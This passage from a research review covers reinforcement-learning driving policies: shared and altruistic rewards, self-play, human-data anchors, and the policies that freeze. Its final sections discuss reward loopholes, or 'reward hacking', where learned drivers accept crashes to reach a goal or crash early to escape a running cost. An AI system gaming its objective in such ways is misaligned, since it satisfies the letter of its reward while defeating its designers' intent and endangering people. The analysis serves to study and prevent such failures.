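The deadlock in the one-shot game was therefore rare in practice. Two rule-based drivers that Killing and colleagues wrote for comparison failed mostly in nearly symmetrical layouts, where both cars had the same options. The learned policies could resolve these layouts even when both cars had the same policy and weight. Killing and colleagues think the policies did this by responding to details of the other car's movement, as the players do in Sequential Chicken.

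The shared reward's contribution is unclear because Killing and colleagues didn't train a population that was selfish throughout, and the learning method also made a difference. Their new method, which used the other car's weight and controls in its value estimates during training, produced policies with an average success rate of 99.1%. A simpler method with the same rewards averaged 97.3%, and the better of the two rule-based drivers reached 96.4%.

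### Making room for a merging car

At a highway merge, the cars that make room may gain nothing themselves. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) studied a merge with four learning cars and 20 simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model to set their speed and another formula to change lanes.

Each learning car's reward used the angle form of social value orientation, with separate terms for other autonomous cars and for human-driven ones. It gave nearby human drivers more weight than distant ones. Every learning car with an altruistic reward also shared a bonus when the merging car got onto the highway. One car typically learned to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it, while the others sped up to open a gap.

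Toghi and colleagues tested whether it was enough to give the altruistic reward to only one of the autonomous cars. The table compares this with giving it to all of them.

| | One altruistic car | All altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Failed merges | 74.4% | 12.2% |
| Episodes with a crash | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| Average distance travelled | 268.5 m | 334.4 m |

The crashes are mostly the same failed merges, because vehicles in this simulator can't stop on the highway or the ramp, and a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. Other crashes occur in at most 0.1% of episodes in the first column and 0.6% in the second. Altruistic rewards made merging possible, but the experiment doesn't show that they made drivers better at avoiding collisions in general.

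The comparison also favours group action by design, because Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions from which no single car could make the merge possible. They also say the merging bonus dominated the training signal, so the cars may have learned to help with this one manoeuvre more than to value other drivers' progress.

When Toghi and colleagues trained cars at angles from 0° to 90°, an intermediate angle produced the fewest crashes and failed merges, so more altruism was not always better. An earlier version of the experiment suggests one reason. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues describe how a car with a high weight on human drivers slowed down and blocked the vehicles behind it until the merging car was safely in. A car with a lower weight braked briefly, then sped up and passed the merging car. Both left enough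 room for the merge, but the first lost more of its own progress.

Such results can also depend heavily on the neural network. In the earlier study's most varied test scenes, merges failed 31.4% of the time with a simple network and 1.0% of the time with one designed to process a sequence of ten images. The researchers trained and tested the cars only on this merge.

### Neighbours, or everyone?

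A car in dense traffic affects many others, so a designer must decide whose rewards it should share. Coordinated Policy Optimization, introduced in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), combines each car's own reward with the average reward of vehicles within 10 metres, using an angle to weight the two. Each car draws its angle from a distribution, which the algorithm adjusts during training to raise the reward of the whole population. The average angle started at zero and tended to rise.

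Peng and colleagues trained between 10 and 40 cars at a time in five settings and repeated each experiment eight times. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

| Reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own only | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Own and nearby average, learned angle | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
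| Nearby average only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest gain was at the intersection, which had no traffic lights. Selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked each other, while cars trained with the combined reward often yielded. In the roundabout the gain was only 2.9 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs.

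Rewarding cars for their neighbours' progress may not explain all of the improvement at the intersection. Peng and colleagues also tried a fixed distribution of angles centred on zero, so that cars were selfish on average. This reached 70.2% at the intersection, about halfway between selfish training and the full method, but only 60.5% at the tollgate, far below selfish training.

The selfish cars might also have improved with more training. Each run lasted about a million simulation steps, or roughly 40 million car steps with 40 cars. Gigaflow's cars, which also had separate rewards, needed up to 100 billion car steps before they merged reliably. The comparison is rough because the simulators and tasks differ, but it suggests that cooperation may not always require shared rewards, and that sharing them could partly be a way to learn it from less experience.

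### Working out who helped

Rewarding each car with the average of all cars' rewards failed completely, which Peng and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to connect one car's behaviour to that average. With 40 cars, if all the rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the combined contribution of the other 39 cars varies about six times as much as the car's own. A team penalty creates the same kind of noise. Averaging only over nearby cars reduces this noise, because a car is more likely to have affected the vehicles next to it.

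The rule may also have discouraged cars from finishing. A car received the average reward only while it was on the road, so it stopped sharing in the other cars' rewards once it reached its destination.

A more precise solution is to penalize each car for the delay it causes. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with a selfish reward for cars choosing routes through a town. To measure an autonomous car's effect on other drivers, they ran the traffic simulation with every car present, ran it again without that car, and compared the other drivers' travel times. They then added a term based on this effect to the car's reward. The formula limits the effect on any one driver to between −1 and 1, so a very long delay to one person counts little more than a moderate one.

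In a small network with two routes, 10 autonomous cars and 12 simulated human drivers, the added term helped the cars find the best combination of routes faster. That combination was also an equilibrium for selfish drivers, so here the term mainly sped up learning.

The second test used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where 10 of 111 drivers switched to autonomous cars. When these cars accounted for the delay they caused to everyone, total travel time fell by about 0.02% compared with selfish training, and the autonomous cars' own travel time fell by about 0.4%. When they accounted only for delays to each other, their own travel time fell by 0.2% and total travel time did not improve. With so few autonomous cars, a large effect on the total was unlikely. The experiment tested route choice, so it provides no direct evidence about yielding or collisions.

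The method takes a lot of computation because it needs an extra simulation for every autonomous car. In the small network, 10 cars with two routes each have 1,024 possible combinations, and evaluating all of them would take 10,240 extra runs. Cars that brake and steer several times a second have far more combinations. Averaging over nearby cars takes much less computation, but it also rewards or penalizes a car for things its neighbours would have done anyway.

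### Leaving it to another driver

A car rewarded for other cars' progress may still leave it to another car to slow down. Suppose several cars could make room for a merging car and only one needs to slow. Slowing reduces a car's own reward by 0.2, and merging gives the merging car a reward of 1. If a car's training reward is the average of its own reward and the merging car's, it loses 0.1 by slowing and gains 0.5 if no other car would have slowed. Slowing therefore raises its expected reward only if the chance that no other car will slow is above 20%.

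With two possible helpers, each slows 80% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and in 4% of cases neither does. With five, each slows only 33% of the time, and in 13% of cases nobody does. This free riding gets worse as the number of possible helpers grows. The shared reward still helps, because a selfish car would never slow in this example. As with Chicken, a visible difference between the cars could remove the problem, for example if the car closest to the merge always slowed.

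### Selfish drivers among considerate cars

Human drivers might also take advantage of cars rewarded for other drivers' progress. In the Chicken game with c = 3, a car trained with equal weights goes only 12.5% of the time, so a selfish driver who always goes would average 0.5 against it. The same driver would average 0 against a selfish car, which goes 25% of the time.

If the car continued to learn, it would soon always wait for this driver. A selfish car would too, but it does better by waiting only if the other driver goes more than 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a car with equal weights. The considerate car also counts half of the other driver's gain as its own, so much of what its passengers lose doesn't show up in its training reward.

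The driving experiments provide little evidence of how serious this would be. Toghi and colleagues point out that people may not return an autonomous car's consideration, but their simulated humans followed fixed formulas and couldn't learn to exploit it. Killing and colleagues found that cars with a weight of 0.3 usually got through even when the other car was selfish. However, they counted a test as successful whenever the cars passed each other safely, so a car could succeed by giving way every time.

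Peng and colleagues replaced some of the learning cars with rule-based ones that did not share their rewards. At the intersection, the success rate with their method stayed near 80% even when rule-based cars made up three quarters of the traffic. In the parking lot, it fell from 65.0% to 38.5%, below the 49.7% for selfish training with the same mix of cars. Driving considerately may have been a disadvantage there, but the rule-based cars' unfamiliar driving could also explain the drop.

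Payments like those in Emergency Merge would at least compensate a car for giving way, and any car could refuse an offer that left it worse off. But the ambulance paid in simulated reward, and its payments were binding. A human driver who wanted priority would have to pay with something of real value, and a system would be needed to determine who had yielded and collect the payment.

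## Drivers with different penalties, and traffic they have not met

A driver judging a gap in traffic can't tell how much risk the oncoming driver will accept or which customs that driver follows. Training among identical copies removes both problems, so self-play traffic can be easier to handle than real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues addressed the first problem with reward conditioning, which gives each car its own random reward weights.

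### One network, many drivers

Besides the collision weight, Gigaflow draws weights for running red lights, comfort, lane position and reversing. Each car observes its own weights and the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their weights, destinations or accelerations. The network can therefore learn to take a tight gap when its own collision weight is 0.1 and to pass it up when the weight is 3. It cannot directly observe whether an oncoming car is reckless, so it needs a way of driving that works with the whole range of drivers.

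The collision weight seems to matter less in everyday driving than several other weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the trained policy on nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of weights, grouped the resulting paths, and ranked the weights by how well they explained the groups. The car's preferred position within its lane ranked first, and the collision weight was not in the top six. Cars rarely come close to crashing in ordinary scenes, and even a car with a collision weight of 0 loses reward for crashing at speed. Gigaflow's cars therefore probably differ more in where and how smoothly they drive than in how much collision risk they take.

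Training ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once. The cars drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, that comes to under $8,000. The roads were much less varied than the traffic. The researchers started with eight maps, containing 136 km of road in total, and stretched and mirrored them into 128 versions.

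They then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. The table compares its scores out of 100 with those of the best earlier systems, each built or trained for that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The nuPlan result is the least informative of the three, because Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner can score above 92 on that benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions. The Waymax score is a formula that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised themselves. Even so, the three benchmarks use different maps and different kinds of traffic, and the policy had not trained on any of the recorded traffic.

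The figure of more than 3 million km between incidents comes from the least varied traffic the policy can produce. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set all 50 cars in each world to drive cautiously, replaced the erratic traffic lights used in training with ordinary ones, and let the cars choose an action 15 times a second instead of about three. The cars then averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. A policy trained among reckless drivers can thus drive very carefully when its weights are set for caution, at least among equally careful copies of itself.

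### Who crashes in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues recorded which drivers crashed into which. They trained their policy on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with up to 48 parked vehicles and some pedestrians on fixed paths. Each driver had its own collision weight C, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and hidden from the others.

In the last tenth of training, drivers with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a driver. Both drivers were below 0.1 in 1% of pairs and 8% of collisions. If the 49% includes those collisions, the total divides as follows:

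| Drivers with C below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collisions relative to an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8.0 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

A pair with one such driver collided about 3.6 times as often as a pair with none, and a pair with two collided about 12.7 times as often, which is close to the square of 3.6. This would be expected if a crash happened only when both drivers failed to avoid it, and a very low weight made each driver 3.6 times as likely to fail. Sisask and colleagues similarly explain that avoiding a collision is a joint effort and one driver has a limited ability to prevent one. On these figures, replacing one of two reckless drivers with a more careful one prevents about 70% of their crashes.

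The calculation probably overstates the weight's effect somewhat, because only drivers with C below 0.5 carry on after a crash and can crash again.

### A game with hidden penalties

The game of Chicken gives a different prediction. Suppose the cost of a crash, c, varies evenly between 0 and 3, and each driver knows only its own. As before, passing alone is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If the other driver goes with probability q, going is the better choice when

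c < 1/q − 1

Drivers below some threshold t therefore go and the rest wait, so q equals t/3. At the threshold, the two choices are worth the same:

t = 3/t − 1, or t² + t − 3 = 0

The solution is t ≈ 1.30, so about 43% of drivers go. Two drivers crash in 19% of meetings, exactly one passes in 49%, and both wait in 32%. If every driver instead had the average penalty of 1.5 and all of them knew it, the mixed equilibrium would give 16%, 48% and 36%. Hidden differences in penalty therefore do little to help drivers coordinate. If drivers could see each other's penalties, they could coordinate by always letting the one with the lower penalty go first.

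In this game, two drivers can crash into each other only if both have penalties below 1.3. The game predicts the Tartu totals surprisingly well. The tenth of drivers with the lowest penalties would be involved in 41% of crashes, and 5% of crashes would be between two of them. If penalties ranged up to 5 instead of 3, these figures would be 48% and 8%, almost exactly what Sisask and colleagues counted.

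But the game wrongly predicts that drivers with weights in the upper part of the range never crash. In Tartu, when one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference to whether they collided, so careful drivers still collided with reckless ones.

The most likely reason is that waiting is completely safe in the game, whereas on a road a reckless driver can hit a waiting car from behind or the side. A careful driver also has to decide before it knows what kind of driver it is facing, and it may already be in the junction when the other car fails to slow down. Raising its own penalty further doesn't give it that information. The policy may also not have learned the best choice for every weight, since the model that produced these figures trained on only 57 years of driving.

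### Sixty-three staged conflicts

Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 conflicts between two cars at junctions and roundabouts in Tartu. One car was on the main road, and the other approached from a side road with a give-way line. They started from positions where they would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. Both cars used the same policy, with every weight at its maximum.

The Tartu cars never crashed, though with so few tests the true crash rate could still be almost 5%. In every test, one car let the other through, which the one-shot game doesn't predict. If two drivers both have a collision penalty of 3 and know it, exactly one passes in only 37.5% of meetings under the mixed equilibrium. If neither knows the other's penalty, both wait every time. The Tartu cars could watch each other and adjust, and each staged scene probably contained some difference in speed or position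 that settled who went first.

The cars did not use the traffic code to decide which one gave way. The car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and the car on the side road in 41%. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way lines from the cars and repeated the tests, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes.

The collision penalty favours neither order. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward yielding at these lines, but they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car yielded.

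The policy treated pedestrians in much the same way. A collision penalty punishes a car for hitting a pedestrian, but not for failing to let one cross first. When a pedestrian was walking across a crosswalk, the car stopped in 14% of 64 scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in the other 15%. When the pedestrian waited at the kerb, the car stopped in 39% of scenes.

### Among copies and among others

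Two groups of drivers that are each safe on their own can crash when they mix. Suppose drivers in the first group always give way to cars on their right, and drivers in the second always give way to cars on their left. Neither group has crashes among its own members. When a car from each group meets at a junction, both stop if the second group's car is on the right of the first group's car. If it is on the left, both go and they crash. Half of such meetings end in a crash, however large the penalty was in training.

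Self-play does not protect against this, because a collision penalty trains a policy to avoid only the kinds of collisions that occur or nearly occur in training. Once all the copies follow the same convention, they rarely crash, and the policy gets no experience of drivers who follow a different one.

To measure how much this matters, Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 recorded Waymo scenes with many crossing paths, near misses and nearby vehicles. They trained a policy in self-play for 10¹¹ steps with a fixed collision weight and no reward conditioning, then tested it in these scenes with seven kinds of traffic. Three came from a separate, reward-conditioned network set to an aggressive, a normal or a cautious style. Another came from SMART, a model that imitates recorded human driving.

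| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The policy was nearly as safe among aggressive drivers as among its own copies, and more than six times as likely to cause a crash among cautious ones. It had probably learned to expect other cars to clear the way quickly. The collision penalty can't explain the difference between normal and cautious drivers, because its weight was 3 for both. The cautious drivers had to reach their goals at under 5 m/s, compared with 20 m/s for the normal ones, and they had higher weights for comfort and lane position.

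The last row is the harshest test because replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so they never brake for it. A real driver would often have prevented the crash, so 21.2% is a poor estimate of how the policy would do among human drivers.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the driving policy saved at intervals during training. Every version had a collision rate close to zero among copies of itself. Against IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with more training.

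A larger collision penalty didn't close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic either. A second policy had a collision weight of 3 instead of 0.5, along with rewards for comfort and lane-keeping, and its gap was even wider. The two policies' rewards differ in several ways, so the larger penalty may not have caused the wider gap.

### Half an hour of human driving

Human recordings could show a policy which customs to follow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used them for this purpose without giving up self-play. They first trained a small network, called the anchor, to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained a second network in self-play with a simple reward: 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. During this second stage, an extra term penalized the policy for differing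 from the anchor:

loss = PPO loss + 0.075·D

D = Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the policy's probability for that action, and the sum is over all available actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the anchor brakes at a gap 80% of the time and otherwise goes. If the policy brakes 70% of the time, D is only 0.03. If it brakes 20% of the time, D is 0.83, and if it brakes 1% of the time, D is 3.2. The term penalizes small differences lightly, but heavily penalizes a policy that almost never does what people usually do. This suits a game like Chicken, where either car can go first without a crash. The reward may be the same both ways, so even a weak preference for the human custom can determine which car goes first.

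Cornelisse and colleagues used 10,000 new Waymo scenes to compare policies that used different amounts of human data. Each policy was trained for 20 billion steps of self-play, or about 63 years of driving.

| Human data | At-fault collisions, human replay | All collisions, human replay | Left the road, human replay | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
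| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Half an hour of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. But the cars also left the road more often. The share that reached their goals without hitting anything or leaving the road was 96.7% with no human data and 96.8% with half an hour. The main gain was therefore a shift from collisions with other cars to leaving the road, which is usually less serious.

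The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured each car's change in velocity on impact, a common indicator of injury risk. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the measured collisions without human data and in 2.0% with it.

Part of the improvement may come from slower driving. The average episode lasted 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, without human data and 64 steps with it. Discounting rewards early arrival, whereas people usually aim to arrive on time. In videos, the policies trained with human data also kept more distance, cut in less and yielded at intersections. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test a policy that had only learned to drive more slowly, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from human customs and how much from lower speeds.

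On the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% even with human data. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because a replayed car can cut in abruptly and leave no room to react.

The results also can't be compared directly with those of Distelzweig and colleagues. In 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, their self-play policy caused a collision with replayed drivers in 9.5% of cases, compared with the 2.1% that Cornelisse and colleagues found without human data. The two groups used the same simulation software, but different rewards, vehicle controls and amounts of training.

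### Larger reference models

A better model of human driving may not make a better anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues describe earlier work by Chang and colleagues (2025), who used SMART as the reference for self-play. SMART had learned from the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes, while the small anchor had learned from 200 scenes, or half an hour of data. SMART also took a lot of compute to run, which limited self-play to a billion steps, a twentieth of what the small anchor allowed. Chang and colleagues also included replayed pedestrians and cyclists in training, so the effect of the reference model is hard to separate from the effect of adding them.

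SMART does less well when it drives by itself. A version trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes with replayed drivers, more than twice the rate for self-play with half an hour of data. Its collision rate was 6.1% when it drove among copies of itself. It resembled human drivers more closely than the self-play policies by a standard measure of realism, but its training had not included other cars that responded to it.

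### Changing the mix of traffic

Training directly against replayed drivers produces the reverse of the self-play problem. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies this way, the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed drivers fell to 0.2–0.3%, the lowest in their study, but the rate was 0.8–1.2% when the policies drove among copies of themselves. These policies had also adapted to the drivers they trained with, which in this case never react.

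A policy trained with a mixture of opponents can still learn to ignore a small minority of them. Suppose most drivers give way when a car is ahead of them and a share m never do. If the car can't tell them apart and the collision penalty is c, it does better to go whenever m is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 3, it ignores any minority smaller than 25% and crashes into every driver in it. With c = 9, the limit is 10%. A larger penalty therefore makes the policy account for rarer kinds of drivers, but it does so by waiting for everyone. To avoid both crashing and always waiting, the car has to approach slowly enough to see what the other driver does and still be able to stop.

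Distelzweig and colleagues' software can add IDM and replayed vehicles to self-play in any proportion, but none of the five planners in their main comparison trained on such a mixture. Gigaflow instead varies the traffic through its random weights and a small share of drivers that brake at random or fail to see other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this approach highly effective, but note that it needs an enormous amount of training and requires designers to choose a good range for every weight.

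Random weights are not enough by themselves, as the Tartu policies show. Both the Tartu and the Gigaflow researchers tested their policies among IDM vehicles in Waymax:

| Policy | Driving experience in training | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | 0.43% |
| Tartu, better model | 57 years | 2.20% |
| Tartu, other model | 630 years | 4.32% |

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In 14% of the 56 failures they examined, the car hit a vehicle that had braked ahead of it or come from the side. In another 11%, the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Experience alone doesn't explain the difference from Gigaflow, since the Tartu model with more experience did worse. Gigaflow's network was also about ten times as large, and its traffic included the erratic drivers.

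Distelzweig and colleagues tried a less demanding remedy that leaves the trained policy unchanged. A rule-based planner proposes 15 ways to follow the lane and predicts the outcome of each over the next four seconds. If every proposal leads to a collision, a departure from the road or no progress, the planner switches to the self-play policy, simulates its eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the best.

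In the 1,000 difficult scenes, this combination reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% among IDM vehicles and from 5.9% to 1.7% among cautious drivers. With replayed drivers, the rate fell only from 21.2% to 14.6%. The combination also reached its goal less often, with the rate among IDM vehicles falling from 80.2% to 66.7%. The rule-based planner alone reached its goal in only 24.8% of those scenes, mostly because it could not change lanes and waited behind whatever was in front of it.

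## Drivers that freeze and drivers that get around the penalty

The rule-based planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested got stuck behind other vehicles because it could not change lanes. A learned driver can change lanes, but it can still learn to stop in the road if moving mostly brought penalties early in training. Other learned drivers keep moving and collect rewards in ways the penalty's designers did not intend.

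### How a learning car stops moving

Freezing starts because random early driving brings many crashes and few arrivals, an imbalance that Cornelisse and colleagues warn about. In an invented example, 80 of 100 cars crash once, 2 arrive and 18 do neither. If a crash deducts 0.75 and an arrival adds 1, the average total is −0.58, which is lower than the 0 a car gets if it never moves.

The value function soon predicts a loss of about that size for a moving car. Hard acceleration causes more crashes than braking because a faster car reaches the road edge sooner, so PPO makes acceleration less probable. The cars slow down and crash less, and their average reward rises from −0.58 towards 0. But slow cars also stop reaching their goals, and they no longer get the steering practice that would make driving worthwhile.

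A stationary car has little chance of discovering that it could do better. The maximum acceleration in this simulator is 4 m/s² and a step lasts a tenth of a second, so a car that accelerates once by chance and then brakes moves only a few centimetres. If it does drive off, it still steers badly and will probably crash.

Cornelisse and colleagues call a value function in this state overly pessimistic. Its estimate may be about right for a car that steers at random, but it is lower than what the car could earn after more practice, which PPO has no way to calculate. They describe freezing as a risk and don't report measuring it. In tests of their finished policy, only 0.14% of cars neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, so that policy had not frozen.

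### When standing still is the best choice

A car may also stand still because the reward favours it. Knox and colleagues propose a test for reward loopholes that can distinguish this from a failure to learn. It compares the return from the car's actual trip with the return from the same trip, changed just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour. If driving off would have earned more, the car has failed to learn to do so. If standing still earns more, further training will not help.

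In the Waymo scenes, freezing is a learning failure by this test. All the recorded drivers reached their endpoints within nine seconds, and a car that repeated one of those trips without crashing would have a return of at least 0.40.

With a larger penalty, the answer depends on how well the car can drive. If arriving earns 1, a crash costs c and ends the trip, and the car succeeds with probability p, driving beats standing still when

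p/(1 − p) > c

The table applies this to four crash costs from earlier sections.

| Origin of the crash cost | c | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues' deduction, if a crash ended the trip | 0.75 | 43% |
| Gigaflow's most careful driver at 10 m/s | 4 | 80% |
| Schester's penalty for the driver at fault, relative to a merge | 100 | 99% |
| San Francisco crash rate, for a 1 km trip | 24,800 | 99.996% |

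In the last two cases, a policy that completes 98% of its trips would do best to stay parked. A penalty strict enough to match human crash rates therefore makes staying parked the best choice for nearly every policy that is still learning.

Both kinds of standstill seem to have occurred. The Sony AI racing agent that pulled over for its opponents still made progress along the track afterwards, so its stopping looks like caution that the reward favoured. Schester's merging cars ended up braking constantly, and Schester describes them as stuck at a poor solution.

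Luo and colleagues use a central coordinator to steer every car through a junction. They say that a large penalty can keep the coordinator from exploring better decisions and make it conservative and inefficient, while a small one can make it aggressive. They chose a penalty of 1,000, equal to the reward for getting one car out of the junction.

To measure this trade-off, researchers would need to vary only the penalty and record crashes, travel times and the share of cars that neither crash nor arrive. Sisask and colleagues come close to this, because drivers with different collision weights shared the same roads in Tartu. They published collisions for each weight but not travel times, so their results don't show how much time the careful drivers lost.

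### Standoffs in CARLA

The Tartu policies became blocked in 17% of their CARLA scenarios. Sisask and colleagues found this happening in two situations. One is the standoff with oncoming traffic described earlier. In the other, the car stops halfway through a tight turn even when it has room to finish.

The reward doesn't seem to favour either kind of stop. A Tartu car loses roughly 0.05 in waypoint rewards for each second of delay. If the other vehicle would then drive on, backing up a few metres would be better than staying in a permanent standoff, because the car would lose a few seconds' worth of reward instead of the reward for every remaining waypoint.

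Unfamiliar situations are a more likely cause than the size of the penalty. In the standoffs, the policy faced CARLA's scripted drivers, which it had not met in training. Sisask and colleagues suggest that the policy had not seen such tight turns in Tartu either. Gigaflow, which trained on CARLA's maps, scored 0.00 for getting blocked on all three sets of routes. The better Tartu model scored between 0.14 and 0.40, and the other scored between 0.60 and 1.36 despite having eleven times as much driving experience.

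Cornelisse and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure by placing goals behind 27 cars whose goals had nearly always been in front of them. Only 53.5% arrived, and 41.7% neither arrived nor hit anything. After 15 minutes of extra training on the same 13 scenes, all of them arrived. The penalty did not change, so it had not made the task impossible to learn.

A blocked road can also lead a car to leave its route instead of stopping. The Tartu policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios. In one case, a car with stopped vehicles between it and its waypoint began its turn, then returned to the main road.

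### Getting frozen cars to move

Cornelisse and colleagues suggest increasing a reward for randomness called an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. With 91 actions, entropy is zero if the car always picks the same one and about 4.5 if it picks all of them equally often.

The size of the entropy bonus needed varies. Cornelisse and colleagues multiply entropy by 0.0001, while *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses 0.005, fifty times as much, and both produced policies that drive. The extra randomness also causes more crashes, which adds to the penalties the bonus is meant to offset. The bonus works best where goals are close enough for a car to reach by chance.

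Choosing training scenes more carefully is another way to supply successes. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of ranking scenes for extra practice. With 1,000 training scenes, the approach reached 99% success on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random selection and cut training time by 77%. One ranking favoured scenes with large advantages, positive or negative, which gave priority to scenes with many crashes, and it beat random selection only slightly. This result fits the idea that a policy learns little from penalties alone, though the study wasn't about frozen cars.

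A time penalty makes standing still less attractive if it is large enough and applies to stationary cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* includes one to discourage stalling, but it totals at most 0.001 over a 20-second episode, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. As printed, the formula also applies only while a car is moving or accelerating, so a parked car would not be penalized. A separate reward of up to 0.1 per episode for moving faster than 2.5 m/s along the lane probably does far more to keep cars moving.

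Time pressure can also lead to collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found that, in their policy's worst failures, cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes to arrive within the nine-second limit. Cars collided and left the road more often in those scenes than in scenes with closer goals.

Raising the penalty gradually addresses the problem in the table more directly. Driving is worthwhile only if c is below p/(1 − p), a limit that rises from 1 when half of all trips succeed to 9 when 90% succeed and 99 when 99% succeed. Knox and colleagues suggest such a schedule, but argue that the true reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how well a car drives. They treat the lower early penalties as a temporary aid to learning, which leaves the best policy unchanged once the penalty reaches its full value.

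Even with a schedule, standing still becomes the best choice again if the penalty rises faster than the policy improves. Raising the penalty also makes the value function's estimates too high until further training corrects them. Qiu and colleagues multiplied their collision penalty by 2.69 during training, a small change compared with the range in the table.

Reward conditioning may have a similar effect without a schedule. A quarter of Tartu's drivers lose less than 0.5 for a crash at 10 m/s, so they have reason to keep driving when more careful drivers would stop. All the drivers share one network, so the careful ones can use the steering skills that the reckless ones learn.

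Removing crashed cars without a deduction avoids the pessimism, but learning then can't start until a car succeeds by chance. Cornelisse and colleagues train on 800 scenes at a time with up to 64 cars in each, for a maximum of 51,200 cars. A full set of episodes contains about 51 successes if one random trip in 1,000 succeeds, but the first success would take about 195 sets on average if only one in ten million does.

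### Crashing on the way to the goal

The same comparison of returns shows where a driver could gain from behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. Researchers often call this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues prefer the term "loopholes", because "hacking" implies that the learner is at fault when it has correctly maximised a flawed reward.

The simplest way around the penalty is to accept a crash because the reward for reaching the goal is larger, as the break-even arithmetic predicts when the penalty is small and fixed. The evidence from driving is indirect. Cars that squeeze through gaps to beat a deadline do crash more, but those crashes may be failed attempts to pass without contact.

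Success measures can miss this behaviour. Koprulu and colleagues let cars carry on after a collision, so a car can crash, reach its goal and still count as a success. One of their rankings scores each scene as p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that arrive. If all ten cars in a scene arrive but five hit something, p is 1 and the scene scores zero, so it gets no priority for further practice. The researchers also tested a stricter version that counts only cars that arrive without colliding or leaving the road. The same scene then has a p of 0.5 and gets the highest possible score, 0.25. This directs practice to such scenes but leaves the reward for crashing unchanged.

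A designer could change the incentive by giving the goal reward only to cars that have hit nothing. A car that crashed early in a drive would then have nothing left to gain, so it might stop and block the road for others. The change would also remove some of the few successes early in training, which would make freezing more likely.

### Crashing to escape a running cost

If a car loses reward at every step and a crash ends its episode, it can cut its losses by crashing early. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, writes out how a crash affects the target that a value estimate is trained to match in Q-learning, a different method from PPO:

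target = r + γ(1 − crash) × (best value in the next situation)

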